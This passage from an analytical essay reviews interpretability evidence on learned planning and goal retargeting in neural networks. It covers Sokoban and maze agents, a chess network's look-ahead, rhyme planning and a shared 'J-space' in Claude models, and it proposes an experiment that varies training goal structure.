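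Neither network had anything like hunger or thirst, so competing drives are not necessary for planning. It is harder to tell from Sokoban whether they are necessary for a *goal-neutral* planner. The boxes and targets are in different places in each level, and the network has to find routes for all of them with the same weights, much as the argument from subgoals would predict. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning in levels with more boxes and targets than usual. But the only kind of goal is still getting boxes onto targets. The edits made the network take a different route to the same result, and did not test whether it could achieve a different result, such as lining the boxes up along a wall.

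The network is also an easy case because it uses its layers repeatedly, which avoids Ivan Vendrov's objection about reusing weights. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet as well, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers. But they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Looking for cheese and looking ahead in chess

The earlier paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) starts from a network's goal rather than its plan. It studies a network that had learned to find cheese in simulated mazes, and identifies 11 channels that seem to track where the cheese is. The researchers could direct the network to a square of their choice by editing these channels. They measured the normalised probability that the network would follow the path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged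 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11.

This is retargeting on a small scale, but moving the cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers missed. The new goals were also all places in a maze. The result does not show that the network planned its route, because it could have arrived by choosing one turn at a time, guided by a learned attraction to the cheese's apparent location.

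Chess gives better evidence of looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines its network with a separate search program, but they studied the network alone, which processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, reasoning that these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

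A chess puzzle might have White sacrifice a knight, Black capture it and White's rook give checkmate. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the checkmate, it must somehow represent the rook's move before either side has moved. Jenner and colleagues tested this by taking the activity for one square from a slightly altered position and inserting it into the network's processing of the original. Doing this for the square where the player's second move would end lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The effect was much smaller for most other squares. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

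Cruz (2025) found traces of future moves in a chess network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The traces went as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the evidence was weak at that distance. The network also seemed to consider more than one line of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one line, the network often chose the first move of the other. How far ahead the network looked, and which of its parts were involved, depended heavily on the type of position.

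How Leela learned weakens these results as evidence against premise 5. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the engine trains by playing against itself, using its search program to choose moves. The network learns to predict how often the search examined each move and who won the game. So Leela had no drives, but part of its training was to reproduce the conclusions of a planner that people had built. The network still had to find its own way to reach those conclusions in a single pass.

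Sandmann and colleagues also found that a correct plan does not always decide the move. They read off the move the network would have made after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate. The network still showed the usual signs of looking ahead, but its last layers had shifted towards safer moves, often away from a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the network's activity against this preference for safety, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

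This matters for retargeting because a network's behaviour may depend on preferences outside its planner. An engineer who replaced the planner's goal would leave the late bias towards safety in place, and that bias could also override plans for the new goal. The puzzles cannot show how Leela would handle a new goal, because each has one winning line and the researchers measured whether the network found it.

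### A rhyme chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when their model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often chooses the second line's rhyme before starting that line. A model that looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word might find none that also made sense. Given a first line that ended with "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it had written any of the second line. It then wrote about hunger "like a starving rabbit".

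When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" into the model's activity at the line break in 25 poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the model wrote a line that ended with the inserted word. In one poem, the first line ended in "light", and the model followed it with a line ending in "green" about a meadow.

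"Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the model's usual aim of rhyming a couplet would not have led it to end the line on "green". The mechanism that builds the line still produced earlier words that suited the new ending. This is what one would expect of a goal-neutral planner, at least within the narrow task of ending a line on a given word. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planning in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

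This planning occurs in more than one model. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares language models on measures of implicit planning, and its observations about the circuits involved are similar to the findings for Haiku.

### One representation with many uses

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared "workspace". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports something similar in Claude models. Such a workspace would matter to premise 5 because a planner that serves many goals needs somewhere to hold the current one.

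For each word in the model's vocabulary, they estimate how a slight change in a layer's activity would affect the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand texts to capture the model's general readiness to use the word rather than the word's role in one sentence. This gives them a pattern of activity for each word. The "J-space" is their name for the activity that a few of these patterns can combine to form. At any moment, it holds around 25 patterns and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

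To replace one concept with another, the researchers swap the amounts of the two patterns and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. In one couplet, the first line ended in "night" and the model planned to end the second with "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", "the coming fight" became "morning light", so the replacement changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

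The researchers also tested whether several processes read the same representation. They gave the model prompts about the capital of France, the language most people speak there and the continent it is on. They then swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in the same way each time, and the model answered all three prompts for China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected new answer was the model's top answer 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the patterns for number words may not match how it represents them.

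Routine work did not depend on the J-space in the same way. After the model read a passage in Spanish, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer about a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each point, except for words the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, the model's score on two-step questions dropped almost to zero, but it could still judge whether a review was favourable or find an answer in a passage.

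Gurnee and colleagues suggest a reason for such a workspace that doesn't involve drives. If intermediate results have a common format, one process can write a result once and many others can read it. Claude has no body with competing needs, yet it seems to have developed the general kind of shared machinery that premise 2 attributes to the need to share a body.

The J-space holds facts and intermediate results as well as intended endings, and it is not itself a planner. Most of the exchanges replaced a fact. In one exception, the researchers told the model that its last choice had made it either happy or sad, then had it choose again. Exchanging the patterns for repeating and switching reversed its choice. This shows that the J-space can carry a strategy, though this one had only two options.

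Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory attributes to the brain. They note, for example, that a language model has no obviously separate input processors and that information passes through its layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the Anthropic report changed during their exchanges with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, which tests the technique but not the larger claims about Claude.

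### Goals that arrive in a prompt

The behaviour of language-model agents shows that users can retarget a whole system without retraining it, and towards a far wider range of goals than a Sokoban network can pursue. A user can ask an agent to repair a program in the morning and to plan a conference in the afternoon, and it will work through a long series of steps towards each.

A system can be this flexible without having any one part that plans. A large hotel can provide a wedding, a business lunch or a room at midnight, depending on what a guest asks for. It may do this through a dozen departments that each follow their own procedures, and have nobody who could plan all three. A guest can easily retarget the hotel by making a different request, but someone who searched the building for a place where its goal is written down might not find one.

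*Searching for Search* raises the possibility that language models are "just using a giant bag of heuristics". This possibility is harder to dismiss because the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including itineraries, recipes, project plans and accounts of how people solved problems. Suppose a user gives a model Benito's task of finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice. Its training data includes text about booking hotels, travelling in groups and what people do when everything is full. The model could produce a sensible plan by continuing the text as a competent person might, with one learned routine leading to the next. The goals that users think of also resemble the goals that people write about, so a model could do well on nearly every request and still be no better than a bag of heuristics on a truly unfamiliar one.

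Long tasks do not remove this doubt. An agent normally writes down its plan and progress and rereads them before the next step, so each step may need only a short-range habit, such as "after a failed test, read the error message". Gurnee and colleagues found a sign that models rely on written text in this way. When they removed the strongest patterns from the J-space, the model's results on school mathematics problems suffered much less if it could write out its working. Some of what looks like internal planning may therefore come from the model writing text and rereading it.

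Stored plans alone cannot explain this, though. If a model knew a thousand kinds of task and a hundred kinds of constraint, and each request combined one task with three constraints, there would be about 160 million combinations. A model could not have memorised a separate plan for each, so it has to select, order and adjust its routines when the request arrives, which is a large part of planning.

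The internal experiments also count against the simplest form of the doubt. Replacing "France" with "China" in one place changed the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents, which should not have happened if every skill were a closed routine with its own representations. A model that chose each word without planning ahead would not have written "morning" because of a rhyme that had yet to come. Heuristics alone do not easily explain why the Sokoban network improved its routes while standing still.

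A weaker doubt remains, which is that a model may have shared representations but use them in many specialised ways, with no general procedure for finding a route to a goal. The continuation in Spanish shows that at least some of the model's processing does not use the shared representation. Even in the tests designed to reveal sharing, the standard exchange worked only about 40 per cent of the time.

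A defender of premise 5 could also object that language models learned from text by people who have drives, so if they contain a planner, it might be a copy of one that competing drives produced. This objection doesn't apply to the Sokoban network, which learned only by playing, but that network's goals are all of one kind. Language models accept goals of many kinds, but neither case combines that range with an origin independent of creatures with drives.

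### Training the same network in different ways

A direct test would train networks of the same design and size in the same mazes for the same number of steps, varying only the structure of their goals.

| Goals during training | What the mechanical animal has to do |
|---|---|
| One fixed goal | Reach the water, which is always in the same place |
| One goal with many subgoals | Fill the trough, after finding a bucket and opening gates that change places every day |
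| Several fluctuating drives | Keep its levels of food, water and warmth near their set-points |
| Goals given as input | Go wherever a signal directs it, with a new signal each day |

The experimenters would then give each network goals it had never pursued. Some should be close to its training, such as reaching an unfamiliar place. Others should be new combinations, such as visiting two places in a given order, or new kinds of goals, such as staying out of sight of a dog.

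Only the fourth network has an obvious place to insert a goal. For the others, the experimenters could look for an internal representation of the goal and edit it, as in the cheese maze. They could also retrain each network briefly on the new goal and count the examples it needed. Although retraining isn't the same as retargeting, a network with a general planner should need fewer examples, because it would only have to learn the new goal. An untrained network would provide a baseline.

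If the animal with drives always found food, water and warmth in the same three places, it would have three destinations while the animal with the bucket had dozens, and that alone might explain any difference between them. The experiment therefore needs two versions of the third network, one with fixed supplies and one whose supplies move as often as the bucket does. If changing needs have an effect of their own, the version with moving supplies should accept new goals more readily than the network with many subgoals.

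Parts of this experiment have been done. Dulberg and colleagues compared two network designs with the same four drives, but did not include a network trained on a single goal. Richens and colleagues also measured the longest sequence of subgoals each agent could handle with an average failure rate of at most 0.04. They recovered more accurate world models from agents that could handle longer sequences, and the error roughly halved when the length quadrupled. This links a wider range of goals to better knowledge of the world. But the agents had different amounts of experience, and all of them were built to plan.

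If premise 5 is true, only the networks with drives will acquire a goal-neutral planner. The premise would be false if the second or fourth network handled new kinds of goal as well as the networks with drives did, and internal edits showed that one mechanism served all those goals. If the networks with drives did better, that would show that drives help in networks of that size and in mazes of that kind, but a larger network or a more varied world might still produce the same planner without drives.
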